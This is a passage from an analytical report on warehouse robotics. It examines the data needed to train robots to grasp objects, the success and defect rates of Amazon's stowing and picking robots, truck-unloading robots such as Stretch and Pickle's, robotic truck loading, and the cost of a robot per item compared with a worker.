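The essay calls this a billion-dollar project and says the two tenfold savings may not multiply. If simulation and video supply much the same information, reaching the target would take closer to seven years. The target may also be too low. The largest AI models now train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026), and a target ten times higher would take ten times as long. All these estimates are still far below 100,000 years, so the dispute is mainly about whether simulation and video contain the right information.

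Goldberg doubts that simulation and online video can teach robots to handle objects. Simulation works well for flying and walking, but grasping depends on friction and tiny changes in shape that are very hard to model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software struggles to recover exact finger movements from a flat image.

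Newer datasets solve part of the video problem. In November 2026, NVIDIA released 100,000 hours of first-person video with hand and head tracking, from a collection of a million hours. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026) points out that tracking makes it easier to translate human movements into robot movements, but that video of hands still lacks force and touch. Robots can still learn from video. According to the database company TigerData, the model V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than a million hours of internet video and under 62 hours of robot data, and could pick up and place objects in two laboratories without training data from the robots there. However, a laboratory table is a much easier setting than a packed bin.

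Brooks thinks the main problem is the missing touch data. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to record them and which parts of the signal mattered. Speech recognition, for example, builds on decades of work on telephone lines. No similar technology has ever existed for storing and replaying touch, so he thinks it is a mistake to expect robots to learn dexterity from video alone.

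Researchers have begun to collect touch data. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes how Daniela Rus's laboratory records fingertip pressure while volunteers chop vegetables and pour liquids. Huxiu's panel blamed the shortage of touch data on sensors and mentioned a dataset of 3,000 hours, which is tiny next to NVIDIA's million hours of video. But Brooks's argument concerns human-level dexterity, and a warehouse can often manage with less. Robin, for example, reached 98 percent on closed parcels with cameras and suction cups. Touch is likely to matter more for fragile goods and crowded bins.

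Goldberg's solution is to use conventional engineering to make specialised robots reliable enough to sell, then collect data from them as they work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. Amazon has an even larger source in Robin, which had handled over 2 billion packages by the time of *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023). This data records real contact and failures, but most of it comes from robots repeating one task, so it may help less with other tasks.

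### Why rare failures matter so much

The number of interventions a robot needs per hour is the number of items it handles per hour multiplied by the share that need a person's help. The table assumes that a robot handles 400 items an hour, about the human rate in the Picking Challenge comparison, and that each intervention takes two minutes of a person's time.

| Items handled without help | Interventions per hour | Average time between them | Robots one person could look after |
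|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 3 minutes | 1.5 |
| 99% | 4 | 15 minutes | 7.5 |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 2.5 hours | 75 |

The last column is a maximum, since it assumes the person never walks anywhere and two robots never fail at once. The difference between a 99 and a 99.9 percent success rate looks trivial in a demonstration, but it changes the number of people needed by a factor of ten. According to The Robot Report, Generalist acknowledged when it launched GEN-1 that some tasks need a success rate above 99 percent to be useful.

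The table includes only failures that need a person. A robot that detects a missed grasp and tries again loses a few seconds. Cartman failed in 28 percent of its attempts but needed a person to correct it in only about 1 percent. Better error detection can therefore save as much labour as better grasping, provided the failure hasn't damaged anything or put the wrong item in a box.

Rare failures are also hard to learn from. At a 99.9 percent success rate, a million picks include only 1,000 failures, and these may involve torn bags, loose lids and labels that peel off under suction. Li and colleagues had to include extra failures in Robin's training data because successes vastly outnumbered them. Many of the model's remaining mistakes came from faulty suction cups, which were not among the features it used. New kinds of failure also keep appearing because retailers keep adding products.

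A warehouse can avoid some of these cases by keeping difficult items away from the robot. Amazon designed its stowing robot for 80 percent of the items in the warehouse. A person first checks each item and removes any that are damaged or unsuitable, such as liquids.

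## How well do robots stow and pick single items in working warehouses?

Amazon's stowing robot, Vulcan Stow, has one of the most detailed public records of any robot that handles loose goods. Hudson and colleagues, the Amazon engineers who built it, want it to stow 80 percent of the items in a warehouse at 300 units per hour, for more than 20 hours a day. When they published their results in 2025, the robot had completed over 500,000 stows in a working warehouse. Amazon's workers stow items by hand more than 14 billion times a year, or about 500,000 times every 19 minutes.

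The engineers analysed the most recent 100,000 attempts, and human observers checked every outcome. The figures are therefore more informative than a demonstration video or a single success rate.

### How the robot divides up the job

A person holds back the elastic bands and pushes other goods aside with one hand while sliding the new item in with the other. People also use the new item itself to wedge a gap open. No robot hand does this reliably, so the engineers gave each part of the job to a different machine:

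1. A person takes each item out of its tote, checks it and lays it flat on a conveyor. One person feeds three robot cells.
2. Items wait in a wall of 32 slots beside each cell.
3. When a pod arrives, four pairs of cameras photograph it. Software estimates how much space the robot could make in each bin.
4. The software matches a waiting item to one of up to 52 bins.
5. A foam disc presses down on the item and turns it to the angle that will fit.
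6. A hook pulls the bands out of the way, which takes less than three seconds.
7. The main arm pushes the other goods aside with its metal plank, if it has to, and feeds the item into the bin.

Several of these steps happen at the same time, which makes up for the arm being slower inside the bin than a person is. The robot can also choose from 1,664 possible pairings of 32 items with 52 bins, and an item that fits nowhere can wait for the next pod.

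The engineers tested software that treats this choice as a bet. For each option it estimates the probability of success (*p*), the time a success would take (*t₁*) and the time a failure would take (*t₂*). If the robot has made *N* stows in time *T*, the expected rate after the next attempt is:

*p* × (*N* + 1)/(*T* + *t₁*) + (1 − *p*) × *N*/(*T* + *t₂*)

The software picks the option with the highest value. A failed attempt wastes more when stowing has gone well, so the software then chooses safer options. It chooses riskier ones when the pods are nearly full and the rate has dropped.

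### What happened in 100,000 attempts

The simplest way to stow an item is to put it into an existing gap, either upright or on top of something else. If there is no gap, the robot can make one by sweeping the other items to one side.

| Method | Attempts | Successful | Unproductive | Defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing gap | 79,795 | 90.7% | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| Sweep | 20,204 | 66.7% | 23.7% | 9.7% |
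| All attempts | 100,000 | 85.86% | 9.31% | 4.83% |

In an unproductive attempt, the robot fails to insert the item but keeps hold of it and sends it back to the wall. In a defect, an item falls on the floor, is damaged or ends up in a bad position, such as hanging out of the bin.

Sweeps often failed because the plank couldn't get between an item and the side of the bin, or because the goods didn't move as far as the software had predicted. Camera-based estimates of the space were 36 millimetres too low on average. When the robot could also use what it had felt during an earlier sweep of the same bin, the average error fell almost to zero. But individual estimates still varied nearly as much (the standard deviation was 34 millimetres, compared with 40 before), and an error of that size can easily determine whether a paperback fits.

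Sweeping is also slow. The published timings, including time lost to failures, work out at about 12 seconds per successful stow into an existing gap and 23 seconds per successful stow with a sweep. Changing the pod takes only about six seconds, so it would often be quicker to send a crowded pod away and wait for an emptier one. However, bins must be packed tightly for the warehouse to hold enough stock, so the robot can't avoid the difficult stows altogether.

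### Almost as fast as a person

In March 2025 the robots stowed an average of 224 units per hour, and people on the same floor averaged 243. This is a fairer comparison than most because both handled similar deliveries and similarly crowded pods. People's speed varied more. They stowed small items very quickly but slowed down for large ones and for bins that required crouching or a stepladder. Hudson and colleagues estimate that if robots filled only the top rows, the people stowing everywhere else would work 4.5 percent faster and no longer need stepladders.

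The timings also suggest that the robots missed their target of 300 stows an hour mostly because some attempts failed. Adding up the times for all 100,000 attempts, and allowing six seconds for a new pod after every eight stows, gives about 243 successful stows an hour. Stoppages and pods with no usable space may explain why the actual rate was lower, at 224. If every attempt had succeeded, with the same mix of methods, the rate would have been about 298, so the arm is already nearly fast enough.

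In a separate test at a single cell, the robot beat the target, averaging 308 units per hour with the standard software and 326 with the software that weighs risks. The March average is a better guide to what the robots can sustain, because the test covered only 922 pods and the cell may have had emptier pods or fewer stoppages than usual.

### How much labour does the robot save?

A robot that works slightly slower than a person can still save a lot of labour, because one person feeds three robot cells. Each cell stows 224 items an hour, so the three stow 672 for every hour the feeder works. A person stowing by hand stows 243 an hour, so output per hour of labour is almost 2.8 times as high with the robots.

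This calculation assumes that the feeder keeps all three cells busy and that nobody spends time on exceptions. The feeder would have to take out, check and place an item every 5.4 seconds. Correll and colleagues put the pace of Amazon's human pickers at roughly five to ten seconds per item, so the feeder would have to work at the fast end of that range, although emptying a tote is easier than searching a pod.

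The robot also can't stow everything. Suppose it stows 80 of every 100 items, as Amazon intends, and people stow the other 20 at their usual rate. The feeder then spends about seven minutes on the robot's share, and people spend another five stowing the rest. Stowing all 100 by hand would take almost 25 minutes, so the robot cuts labour by about half. Two-fifths of the remaining labour goes on the 20 items the robot can't handle. The true share could be higher, because those items are probably slower than average for people too.

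### Why defects matter more than speed

A cell has to make about 261 attempts to complete 224 stows an hour. If 4.83 percent of those attempts end in a defect, as in the 100,000 attempts, each cell would produce 12 to 13 defects an hour. About ten of these would be items on the floor, and the robot would damage something roughly once every hour and a half.

One feeder's three cells would therefore produce about 38 defects an hour. The next table shows how many items the cells would stow per hour of human labour, depending on how long a person takes to fix each defect. These repair times are assumptions.

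| Human time per defect | Stows per hour of human labour |
|---|---|
| None | 672 |
| 1 minute | 412 |
| 2 minutes | 297 |
| 3 minutes | 233 |

At three minutes per defect, the robots would need more labour than stowing by hand. They probably do better than this in practice, because one worker can pick up several fallen items in one trip, and people also drop and damage things when they stow. But the table shows that a defect rate below 5 percent can quickly use up the labour savings.

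Cutting defects would increase output per hour of labour much more than making the robot faster. If each defect takes two minutes, raising every cell from 224 to 300 stows an hour would increase output per hour of labour from 297 to about 335. Cutting defects to 1 percent of attempts at the current speed would increase it to about 533.

Hudson and colleagues similarly write that further scaling will require "a disproportionate focus on reducing defects", since an unproductive attempt only wastes time while a dropped or damaged item needs a person. They also say that damage must be very rare for the system to be commercially viable. The robot damaged something in 0.24 percent of attempts. At that rate, robots making 80 percent of Amazon's 14 billion yearly stows would cause damage about 27 million times a year.

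Some causes of damage look easy to fix. The gripper always squeezed with the same force, which crushed some lightweight boxes and caused 10 percent of the damage. A weaker grip would still hold most of these boxes. Damage to books is harder to prevent because their pages can catch on a neighbouring item and fold back during insertion, even when the overlap is tiny. This caused 14 percent of the damage.

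Other defects came from choices that favoured speed. In 4.8 percent of stows, the hook failed to clear the bands completely, and a stretched band can fling an item back out of the bin. The robot continued because 60 percent of these attempts still succeeded and trying took only one to four more seconds. This makes sense for maximising stows per hour, but these cases caused 19 percent of the drops. The engineers say they will have to change this behaviour as the system grows, and they are developing software to determine when the robot should abandon a stow.

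### Parcels, cans and cereal boxes

Results are much better for Amazon's Robin arms, which feed closed parcels to the sorting robots, a step called induction. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to improve this process, which already worked about 98 percent of the time. The software repeatedly shifts or rotates a planned grip slightly, in whichever direction raises the predicted chance of success. For example, it might move the suction cups away from a label that could tear off.

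The miss rate was 2.23 percent over one million picks with the existing software and 1.80 percent over one million with this method, a reduction of about a fifth. That is about 4,300 fewer misses per million parcels. Some of those misses would have dropped a parcel outside the conveyor, where a person would have had to retrieve it. The training data came from variations on only 1,000 real picks.

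Other problems didn't improve. In about 4.5 percent of cases, with or without the new method, the software found no grip that the arm could reach safely. The robot also lifted two or more parcels at once slightly more often, perhaps because its grip was better. These picks took place in test cells that resembled the real operation. An earlier comparison on live Robin arms, which Huxiu describes, found a gain of 1.45 percentage points from choosing grips with a learned model, over roughly 1.16 million picks for each method. Both studies suggest that learning from experience improves a mature system by about a percentage point at a time.

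A robot with a high success rate can still be very slow. In *From Pixels to Shelf*, Peron, Fernandez-Ayala and Segelmark (2025) had a one-armed wheeled robot restock shelves in a mock supermarket. It picked up and placed 98 percent of 724 items, a better rate than Amazon's stowing robot achieved. But it averaged 68 seconds per item, or about 53 items an hour, and people do the work about ten times faster.

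The task was also simpler than stowing. The robot handled only cans and small boxes, worked as if the shop were closed for the night, and found its position from printed markers on the shelves. It left about three centimetres between most products, while shops normally leave about three millimetres. Every failed pick involved a product for which the researchers had not trained a dedicated recognition model. Peron and colleagues attribute about 80 percent of the speed gap between the robot and human shelf-stackers to hardware and 20 percent to software, so better AI alone would still leave this robot much slower than a person.

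### Taking any item or finding the right one

Amazon uses different robots for consolidating stock, where almost any item will do, and for picking the particular item a customer ordered.

Amazon's Sparrow robot, introduced in 2022, uses suction to lift individual products. It can handle 65 percent of the more than 100 million items in Amazon's catalogue, according to an Amazon figure in The Robot Report. It has trouble with loose or complicated packaging. GeekWire reported in 2023 that a hardback could slip out of its dust jacket and fall, though this was becoming less common.

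Amazon uses its Sparrow robot arm for a job that avoids much of the searching. At a Houston warehouse, people take ordered goods out of storage containers, which leaves many containers partly empty. According to Huxiu, Sparrow then combines the leftovers so that full containers go back into storage. If all the leftovers have to move, the arm can start with whatever is on top instead of looking for a particular item.

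Wang and colleagues describe the same advantage for Amazon robot arms that pick loose items from piles. To work quickly, the software should choose the item and grip most likely to succeed. The data from these robots contains about 11 successful picks for every failure, or roughly 92 percent. That rate depends on letting the robot leave difficult items until later, when the items on top of them may be gone.

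Vulcan Pick, the companion to Amazon's stowing robot, has to find a specific product in a fabric pod. According to Amazon, the pod's compartments are about a foot square and hold up to ten items on average. Goods are scattered almost at random among the pods, which helps the robots that carry the pods because several workstations are less likely to need the same one at once. But it also means that a picking robot has to deal with a different jumble of items in every compartment.

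Park, Kulick and colleagues explain in *Vulcan Pick* why it is harder for a robot to pick from a shelf than from an open box. When a robot lifts an item straight up out of a box, gravity holds the neighbouring items down. It has to pull an item off a shelf sideways, which can drag others along, and the item drops suddenly once it clears the edge.

Software first examines photographs of the bins and sends human pickers the requests that look too difficult for the robot. At the robot's station, one arm holds the bands open while a second finds the item and grips it with suction, using a camera on its wrist to watch for anything else coming out. A conveyor rises to just below the bin, the item slides onto it, and a third arm puts the item in a tote. The system can handle items weighing up to 2.27 kilograms.

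Over six months, Vulcan Pick handled more than 12,000 customer orders in a working warehouse, with a success rate of over 90 percent. If each order was for one item, a person taking five to ten seconds per item could have picked them all in about 17 to 33 hours. The trial was mainly meant to test the technology and its connection to the warehouse's software, not to handle a large volume of orders.

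The 90 percent figure also leaves out many of the requests that the robot couldn't complete. Huxiu gives a fuller breakdown for January to March 2025:

| Stage | Requests | Share of requests sent to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the screening and went to the robot | 6,561 | 100% |
| Robot tried to extract the item | 5,157 | 78.6% |
| Robot extracted the item | 4,690 | 71.5% |

The robot succeeded in 90.9 percent of the attempts it made, but in only 71.5 percent of the requests it received. Most of the other requests ended before the arm reached for the item, because the robot couldn't clear the bands, identify the product, or find a safe way to grip it. Stopping early protects the goods, but a mobile robot then has to carry the whole pod to a human picker, and the extra journeys can add to congestion.

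Park and colleagues want the system to handle up to 80 percent of customer requests. If the robot were sent that many and completed 71.5 percent of them, people would still pick 43 of every 100 items. Stricter screening would raise the robot's success rate and prevent some wasted journeys, but would leave more work for people. These figures come from an early trial, and the robot may well have improved since.

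Researchers outside Amazon have also found it hard to pick specified objects. *Towards Reliable Sequential Object Picking in Clutter* (2026) describes the robot that came second in a 2025 competition, where robots had to take objects from a cluttered bin in a set order. In the laboratory, it retrieved an average of 68 percent of the objects within the time limit. In its three competition runs, it picked one, one and eight objects in the right order, and program errors spoiled the first two. This was a research prototype, so its results are weak evidence of what a commercial picking arm could do after years of development.

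### From a working robot to a large fleet

Amazon says that its Vulcan robot can handle about three-quarters of the products the company sells and can call for a person when it can't move something. Amazon used the robots to pick and stow items in Spokane, Washington, and Hamburg, Germany. They work mainly on the highest and lowest shelves, which are the most awkward for people.

Blue Jay, a multi-arm system that Amazon announced in October 2025, could handle a similar range. According to Greenawalt, it combined three robotic stations into one and could already pick, stow and consolidate about 75 percent of the types of items Amazon stores. Simulation helped engineers develop it in just over a year, whereas earlier robots had taken three or more. Amazon was testing it at a site in South Carolina and planned to make it a core part of its same-day delivery warehouses, but had dropped it by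 late February 2026.

Handling robots remain a small part of Amazon's fleet. In October 2026 Scott Dresser, a vice president at Amazon's robotics division, said most of the company's robots transport goods. According to Huxiu, Amazon had deployed only a few thousand arms that handle products or parcels directly, including those that sort closed parcels. The company expected to more than double the number of arms during 2026, and Dresser expected wider use of Vulcan in 2027.

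Amazon might need relatively few stowing robots to change the work substantially. A cell that stowed 224 items an hour for 20 hours every day would stow about 1.6 million items a year. Around 6,850 such cells could make 80 percent of the stows that people now do by hand, before allowing for busy seasons, repairs and warehouses too small to keep a cell occupied. That is a large order for a machine with several moving arms, but it is less than 1 percent of the million robots Amazon already runs. At the 2025 defect rate, however, the cells would produce about 86,000 defects an hour with all of them running.

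## How far has truck unloading been automated?

Robots unload trucks faster than people at some warehouses, but they still do only a tiny share of the work. Unloading suits them better than stowing or picking single items, because most of the load is cardboard boxes and it rarely matters which box comes out first.

### Hot containers and simple boxes

Ocean containers often arrive floor-loaded because loose boxes fill the space better than pallets do. Someone then has to work inside the metal container, without heating or cooling, to empty it. MIT EECS's *Robots that spare warehouse workers the heavy lifting*, a profile of the start-up Pickle Robot, reports that containers in the California desert can reach 130°F (54°C) in summer. In 2018 Pickle's founders watched 15 people unload trucks at a UPS warehouse on a winter night shift. None of the 15 workers had been there for more than 90 days.

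Weather can be a problem for robots too. Boston Dynamics specifies an operating temperature range of 41 to 113°F (5 to 45°C) for its unloading robot, Stretch, so the hottest containers in the desert are outside its limits.

Boxes of different sizes also shift during the journey, stacks lean, and removing one box can bring down its neighbours. Tim Tetzlaff, global head of digital transformation at DHL Supply Chain, says in Automated Warehouse's *From case unloading to picking and beyond with DHL and Boston Dynamics* that the first laboratory tests used standardised boxes. DHL then sent Boston Dynamics the kind of boxes its warehouses receive, including wet and dented ones and some with the tape coming off, which helped the engineers develop a better gripper.

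Unloading a truck avoids much of what makes picking and stowing difficult. A closed box has flat sides that suction cups can hold, and the robot can start with any box it can reach. It puts the box on an open conveyor instead of into a crowded bin. The robot also has more space as it unloads, unlike a robot stowing items in a bin that is filling up.

### How Stretch and Pickle's robot work

Stretch is a suction arm on a wheeled base about the size of a pallet. Its seven joints are one more than it strictly needs, which helps it reach around obstacles. Halsing (2025), in *Boston Dynamics Stretch unloads shipping containers for DHL*, and the manufacturer's brochure, Boston Dynamics' *Heavy Lifting for Peak Throughput*, describe how it empties a trailer:

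1. A worker drives the robot into place with a handheld controller and starts it from a console.
2. Cameras on a separate mast find the boxes, and software decides which to take.
3. The gripper takes hold of a box, or sometimes several. Sensors weigh the load as the arm lifts it. The robot stops if a box is too heavy, and it moves heavy boxes more slowly so that it doesn't throw them.
4. The arm swings round and places the box on a telescopic conveyor. Meanwhile, the cameras get a clear view of the remaining load.
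5. The conveyor extends as the robot moves deeper into the trailer.
6. After the last box, the robot picks up any that have fallen, then backs out.

Pickle mounts an industrial arm from the German company KUKA on its own mobile base. The robot also uses suction, but it carries a conveyor on board and can drive itself to the dock. According to MIT EECS, Pickle's founders were running out of money when they built an early prototype that could unload reliably for only about 20 seconds at a time. They put a video of it online, and hundreds of potential buyers contacted them. Pickle then spent a year testing its first full system at a customer's site.

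| | Stretch | Pickle's robot |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum box weight | 50 pounds (23 kg) | 50 pounds (23 kg) |
| Box size | Sides of 6 to 36 inches | 5-inch cubes to boxes of 24 by 30 inches |
| Quoted speed | 600–800 boxes an hour | 400–1,500 boxes an hour |
| Getting into the trailer | A worker drives it | It drives itself |

These are the manufacturers' own figures. Pickle says its robot's speed depends on the size and weight of the boxes, so the top of the range probably applies only to small, light ones. It also says the robot empties a typical truck in about two hours. Containers arriving at Randa, a clothing company that uses Pickle's robot, hold 800 to 1,200 boxes each, according to Automated Warehouse's *Randa Apparel deploys Pickle Robot to unload trucks*. If a typical truck holds about as many, the robot unloads 400 to 600 boxes an hour, which is near the bottom of the range.

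### Is a robot faster than a person?

The best figure from a customer's warehouse comes from DHL's site in Columbus, Ohio. A Wall Street Journal article excerpted by Human Progress reports that a Stretch robot there unloads around 580 boxes an hour, almost twice the rate of a person. The robot's rate is slightly below the manufacturer's range, and the comparison implies that a person unloads about 300 boxes an hour.

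Other comparisons are less favourable to the robot. When Boston Dynamics introduced Stretch in 2021, Engadget described 800 boxes an hour as equivalent to a human worker's pace. Tetzlaff's account partly explains the difference. He puts Stretch at 700 boxes an hour and says a person may be faster for the first hour but can't keep up that pace for even two. The average over a whole shift is the more useful comparison, since trucks arrive all day. But the Columbus figure covers only one robot, and DHL isn't a neutral judge because it has helped to develop Stretch since 2018.

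Interruptions also reduce the robot's hourly rate. At 700 boxes an hour, a robot would empty a container of 1,000 boxes in about 86 minutes. If ten boxes need a person's help and each stops the robot for five minutes, including the wait for someone to arrive, the container takes 136 minutes and the rate drops to about 440 an hour. Three or four such stops would reduce the rate from 700 an hour to roughly the rate in Columbus. Brian Gaunt, a DHL vice president, told Halsing that waiting for someone to come and help can significantly degrade performance.

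### What people still do

Ideally, a worker would start Stretch and it would run for an hour or two without needing attention. Alex Perkins, its chief roboticist, told Halsing that this doesn't happen in practice, because there are things the robot isn't designed to do.

Some of the remaining work is setup. Someone has to open the trailer and drive Stretch from one dock door to the next, though the robot can now leave an empty trailer by itself.

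Unsuitable freight also leaves work for people. Stretch accepts only rectangular cardboard boxes with taped or glued flaps, though ordinary wear and tear is fine. Tetzlaff gives canoes and ironing boards as examples of items it can't unload. The robot also calls for a person if a box has come open or loose products are on the floor.

Fallen boxes are less of a problem than they used to be. When DHL first put Stretch to work, the company still wanted the robot to get better at recovering fallen boxes and to need fewer human interventions, according to Robotics 24/7's *DHL Supply Chain achieves first commercial deployment of Boston Dynamics’ Stretch robot*. By 2025 the robot could usually carry on after a whole stack had fallen over. However, if a collapse burst the boxes, a person would have to clear the loose products from the floor.

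Stretch uses laser sensors to monitor the area around itself and the container, and it shuts down immediately if anyone enters, according to Automated Warehouse's *Gap integrates Boston Dynamics Stretch robot to unload trailers*. A person therefore can't help it clear a difficult load while it is running.

Boston Dynamics says that its Stretch robot unloads every floor-loaded container at some sites, but these sites probably receive freight that suits the robot unusually well. DHL first used Stretch at a warehouse for a clothing company, and Gap, Asics and Puma are also customers. Clothes and shoes tend to arrive in large numbers of ordinary cartons, so success at these sites is weak evidence that Stretch could unload trailers full of furniture or mixed parcels.

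Parcel companies have to unload a wider variety of packages. FedEx has worked with the robotics company Berkshire Grey on a different machine, called Scoop, which has two arms with suction grippers. Its designers aimed for a steady flow of packages rather than the most efficient handling of each one. FedEx (2026) said in February that a pilot was under way and that the first systems would be in operation later that year. People can still step in to handle exceptions.

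### How much do the robots unload?

By December 2026 Stretch robots had unloaded more than 50 million boxes, according to company figures in Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). The worldwide fleet was unloading about 800,000 a week. At that pace 50 million boxes would take a little over 14 months. Stretch has been in commercial use since 2023, so the fleet must have unloaded far fewer boxes a week for most of that time. The weekly figure may be higher than usual because the company published it during the holiday season.

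At the quoted speed of 600 to 800 boxes an hour, 800,000 boxes take between 1,000 and 1,333 robot-hours. A person working at half the speed of the Columbus robot would unload 290 an hour and need about 2,760 hours, which is a week's work for roughly 70 full-time employees. The actual number of employees would be somewhat higher, since people don't spend every paid hour lifting boxes, but the whole fleet still unloads no more than the staff of a few busy docks.

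Boston Dynamics announced the milestone without saying how many robots were in the fleet. The next table shows what different fleet sizes would mean, assuming each robot unloads 700 boxes an hour.

| Robots in the fleet | Boxes per robot per week | Hours of unloading per robot per week |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 53,333 | 76 |
| 40 | 20,000 | 29 |
| 100 | 8,000 | 11 |

The fleet probably has at least 40 robots. DHL had ten in June 2025 and planned to double that by the end of the year. The supermarket company Lidl planned to add 22 during 2026, according to Automated Warehouse's *Lidl to unload containers with Stretch robots from Boston Dynamics in 2026*. If both followed their plans, they would have 42 in total, and Stretch has at least ten other customers. The average robot would then unload for less than 30 hours a week, although its battery can last for two eight-hour shifts a day. It may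 spend the rest of the time waiting for trailers or human help, or it may work more slowly than advertised. A site with few deliveries will also take longer to recover the cost of a robot.

There is no good count of all the boxes unloaded from trucks, but FedEx alone moves 17 million packages a day, according to Fortune (2026). The Stretch fleet's output for a week is about 5 percent of that. The comparison is rough, because Stretch mostly unloads stock arriving at warehouses rather than parcels. It also understates the difference, since many FedEx packages go on and off several vehicles.

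DHL Supply Chain has 188,000 employees, and unloading takes up more than 10 percent of its labour. If that share applied to all employees, unloading would amount to about 18,800 full-time jobs, though the real number may be lower because some employees don't work in warehouses. By comparison, all the world's Stretch robots together do the work of about 70 people.

### Orders for more than 1,000 robots

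Fleets may grow much larger. In May 2025 DHL signed an agreement with Boston Dynamics that could add more than 1,000 Stretch robots, which it hopes to have by 2030. Tao (2025), in *DHL orders 1,000 additional robots from Boston Dynamics*, describes the agreement as a memorandum of understanding, which is usually a statement of intent rather than a binding order. At the time, DHL had more than 7,500 robots of all kinds, according to Automated Warehouse's *DHL buying 1,000+ Stretch robots from Boston Dynamics*, and only about one in 750 was a Stretch.

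The plan also depends on Stretch taking on new tasks. Tetzlaff expects deployment to speed up as the robot becomes able to unload more complex freight and do case picking (collecting full boxes from shelves and stacking them on a pallet). Case picking takes up 15 percent of DHL's labour, more than unloading does. But to do it, the robot would have to drive through the aisles, find the right products and avoid stacking heavy items on fragile ones, such as laundry detergent on crisps.

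Suppose DHL did get 1,000 robots and used them all for unloading. If each replaced two people on each of two daily shifts, they would do the work of 4,000 people. That is about a fifth of the 18,800 jobs in the rough estimate above, so people would still do most of DHL's unloading.

UPS has reportedly ordered about 400 truck-unloading robots from Pickle for $120 million and plans to deploy them from the second half of 2026 into 2027. These details come from unnamed people quoted in a Bloomberg story, which Transport Topics ran as *UPS Purchases 400 Robots to Unload Trucks in Automation Push*. UPS acknowledged working with Pickle but kept the contract private, and Pickle declined to comment.

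By early December 2026, no public source had clearly confirmed that these deliveries had begun. In mid-2026 UPS said that 68.5 percent of its US volume passed through buildings with automation. Supply Chain Dive lists trailer unloading systems among the technology UPS has deployed, but the 68.5 percent includes every package that passes through such a building, even if a person unloaded it from the truck.

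The reported order is large for this industry but small for a national parcel network. If each robot emptied a truck every two hours for eight hours a day, 400 of them would empty about 1,600 trucks a day. FedEx loads tens of thousands of trailers a day in the United States, all of which have to be unloaded.

### Why is loading harder than unloading?

A robot unloading a trailer can see the front of the load and choose the easiest box, while a robot loading one has to take packages in whatever order the conveyor delivers them. *Autonomous truck loading powered by Physical AI*, the robotics company Dexterity's account of its work with FedEx, says that package sizes and weights are random and that workers don't know what is coming next.

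Each decision therefore affects later ones. Suppose a trailer is 100 inches wide and the robot has placed three 30-inch boxes side by side. It can leave the ten-inch gap in case a narrow package arrives, or cover the gap with a wide package and lose the space. The better choice depends on packages the robot hasn't seen yet. Amazon's stowing robot reduces a similar problem by keeping 32 items waiting in a wall of slots, but a dock has less room to set aside large parcels.

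A loading robot also has to build dense walls of boxes that stay standing, without putting heavy packages on weak ones or leaving a column that will tip over when the truck brakes. A robot that drops a box while unloading can detect the mistake immediately and try again, but a badly built wall may collapse hours later on the road, where the robot can't correct it and may never get data about what went wrong.

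Packing loosely would be safer for a robot but expensive for the carrier. If robots packed 5 percent less into each trailer than people do, a network that fills 20,000 trailers a day would need about 1,050 more to carry the same packages. A loading robot could therefore match a person's speed and still cost more overall.

FedEx and Dexterity introduced a two-armed loading robot in September 2023. Heavy Duty Trucking explained at the time that the arms have to work quickly without hitting each other or the trailer walls. The current version, called Mech, uses cameras, depth sensors and touch. Dexterity's software predicts how each placement will affect the load, then tries to balance space, stability and speed.

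FedEx spent almost three years on development and testing before it announced a larger deployment. In July 2026 Dexterity (2026) and FedEx said they were expanding from the pilot site to a hub in Hagerstown, Maryland. They did not say how many robots they would use there, how fast Mech loads or how tightly it packs a trailer compared with a person.

Kawal Preet, FedEx's executive in charge of planning and engineering, told investors in February 2026 that the company would automate loading and unloading at thousands of dock doors in more than 20 US hubs "over the next few years" (*Earnings Transcript Investor Day 2026*, 2026). Automated unloading will probably spread before automated loading, since several companies already sell unloading robots, while FedEx has only just moved its loading robot beyond the pilot site.

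## When does a handling robot cost less than a worker?

A robot meets the cost threshold when it handles each item for less than a worker does. Its cost per item is:

(annual capital cost + maintenance + software + human supervision and exception handling) ÷ (hours used per year × units per hour)

The worker's cost per item is the loaded hourly wage (pay plus payroll taxes and benefits) divided by the worker's units per hour.

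Most of a handling robot's costs stay the same whether it works 500 hours a year or 5,000. Labor costs are much easier to adjust because an employer can change a worker's hours, so whether the robot costs less depends heavily on how busy the warehouse is.

### A worked example

UPS reportedly ordered 400 truck-unloading robots for $120 million, or $300,000 per robot. The other terms are private, so this example takes some inputs from other sources and assumes the rest. Several come from Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid warehouse robot Digit. Huxiu reports that Agility puts a worker's loaded wage at $30.50 an hour and charges $36,000 a year for software and maintenance.

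- **Capital:** $300,000 spread over five years, or $60,000 a year, ignoring interest.
- **Maintenance and software:** $36,000 a year, as for Digit.
- **Use:** one shift, or 2,000 hours a year.
- **Speed:** 500 boxes an hour for the robot and 300 for a person, in line with the unloading rates above.
- **Human help:** five minutes per hour of operation for setup, plus two minutes for each exception. One box in 100 causes an exception.

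The robot unloads a million boxes a year. It needs 15 minutes of human help per hour, which costs $15,250 a year and brings the robot's total annual cost to $111,250, or 11.1 cents a box. A person costs 10.2 cents a box. If the robot also works a second shift, its cost falls to 6.3 cents a box.

The next table changes one input at a time. All costs are in cents per box.

| Input changed | Robot, one shift | Robot, two shifts | Person |
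|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1 | 6.3 | 10.2 |
| Exceptions: 0.1% of boxes | 10.2 | 5.4 | 10.2 |
| Exceptions: 5% of boxes | 15.2 | 10.4 | 10.2 |
| Robot speed: 400 an hour | 13.7 | 7.7 | 10.2 |
| Robot speed: 600 an hour | 9.4 | 5.4 | 10.2 |
| Loaded wage: $20 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Loaded wage: $40 | 11.6 | 6.8 | 13.3 |
| Robot price: $150,000 | 8.1 | 4.8 | 10.2 |

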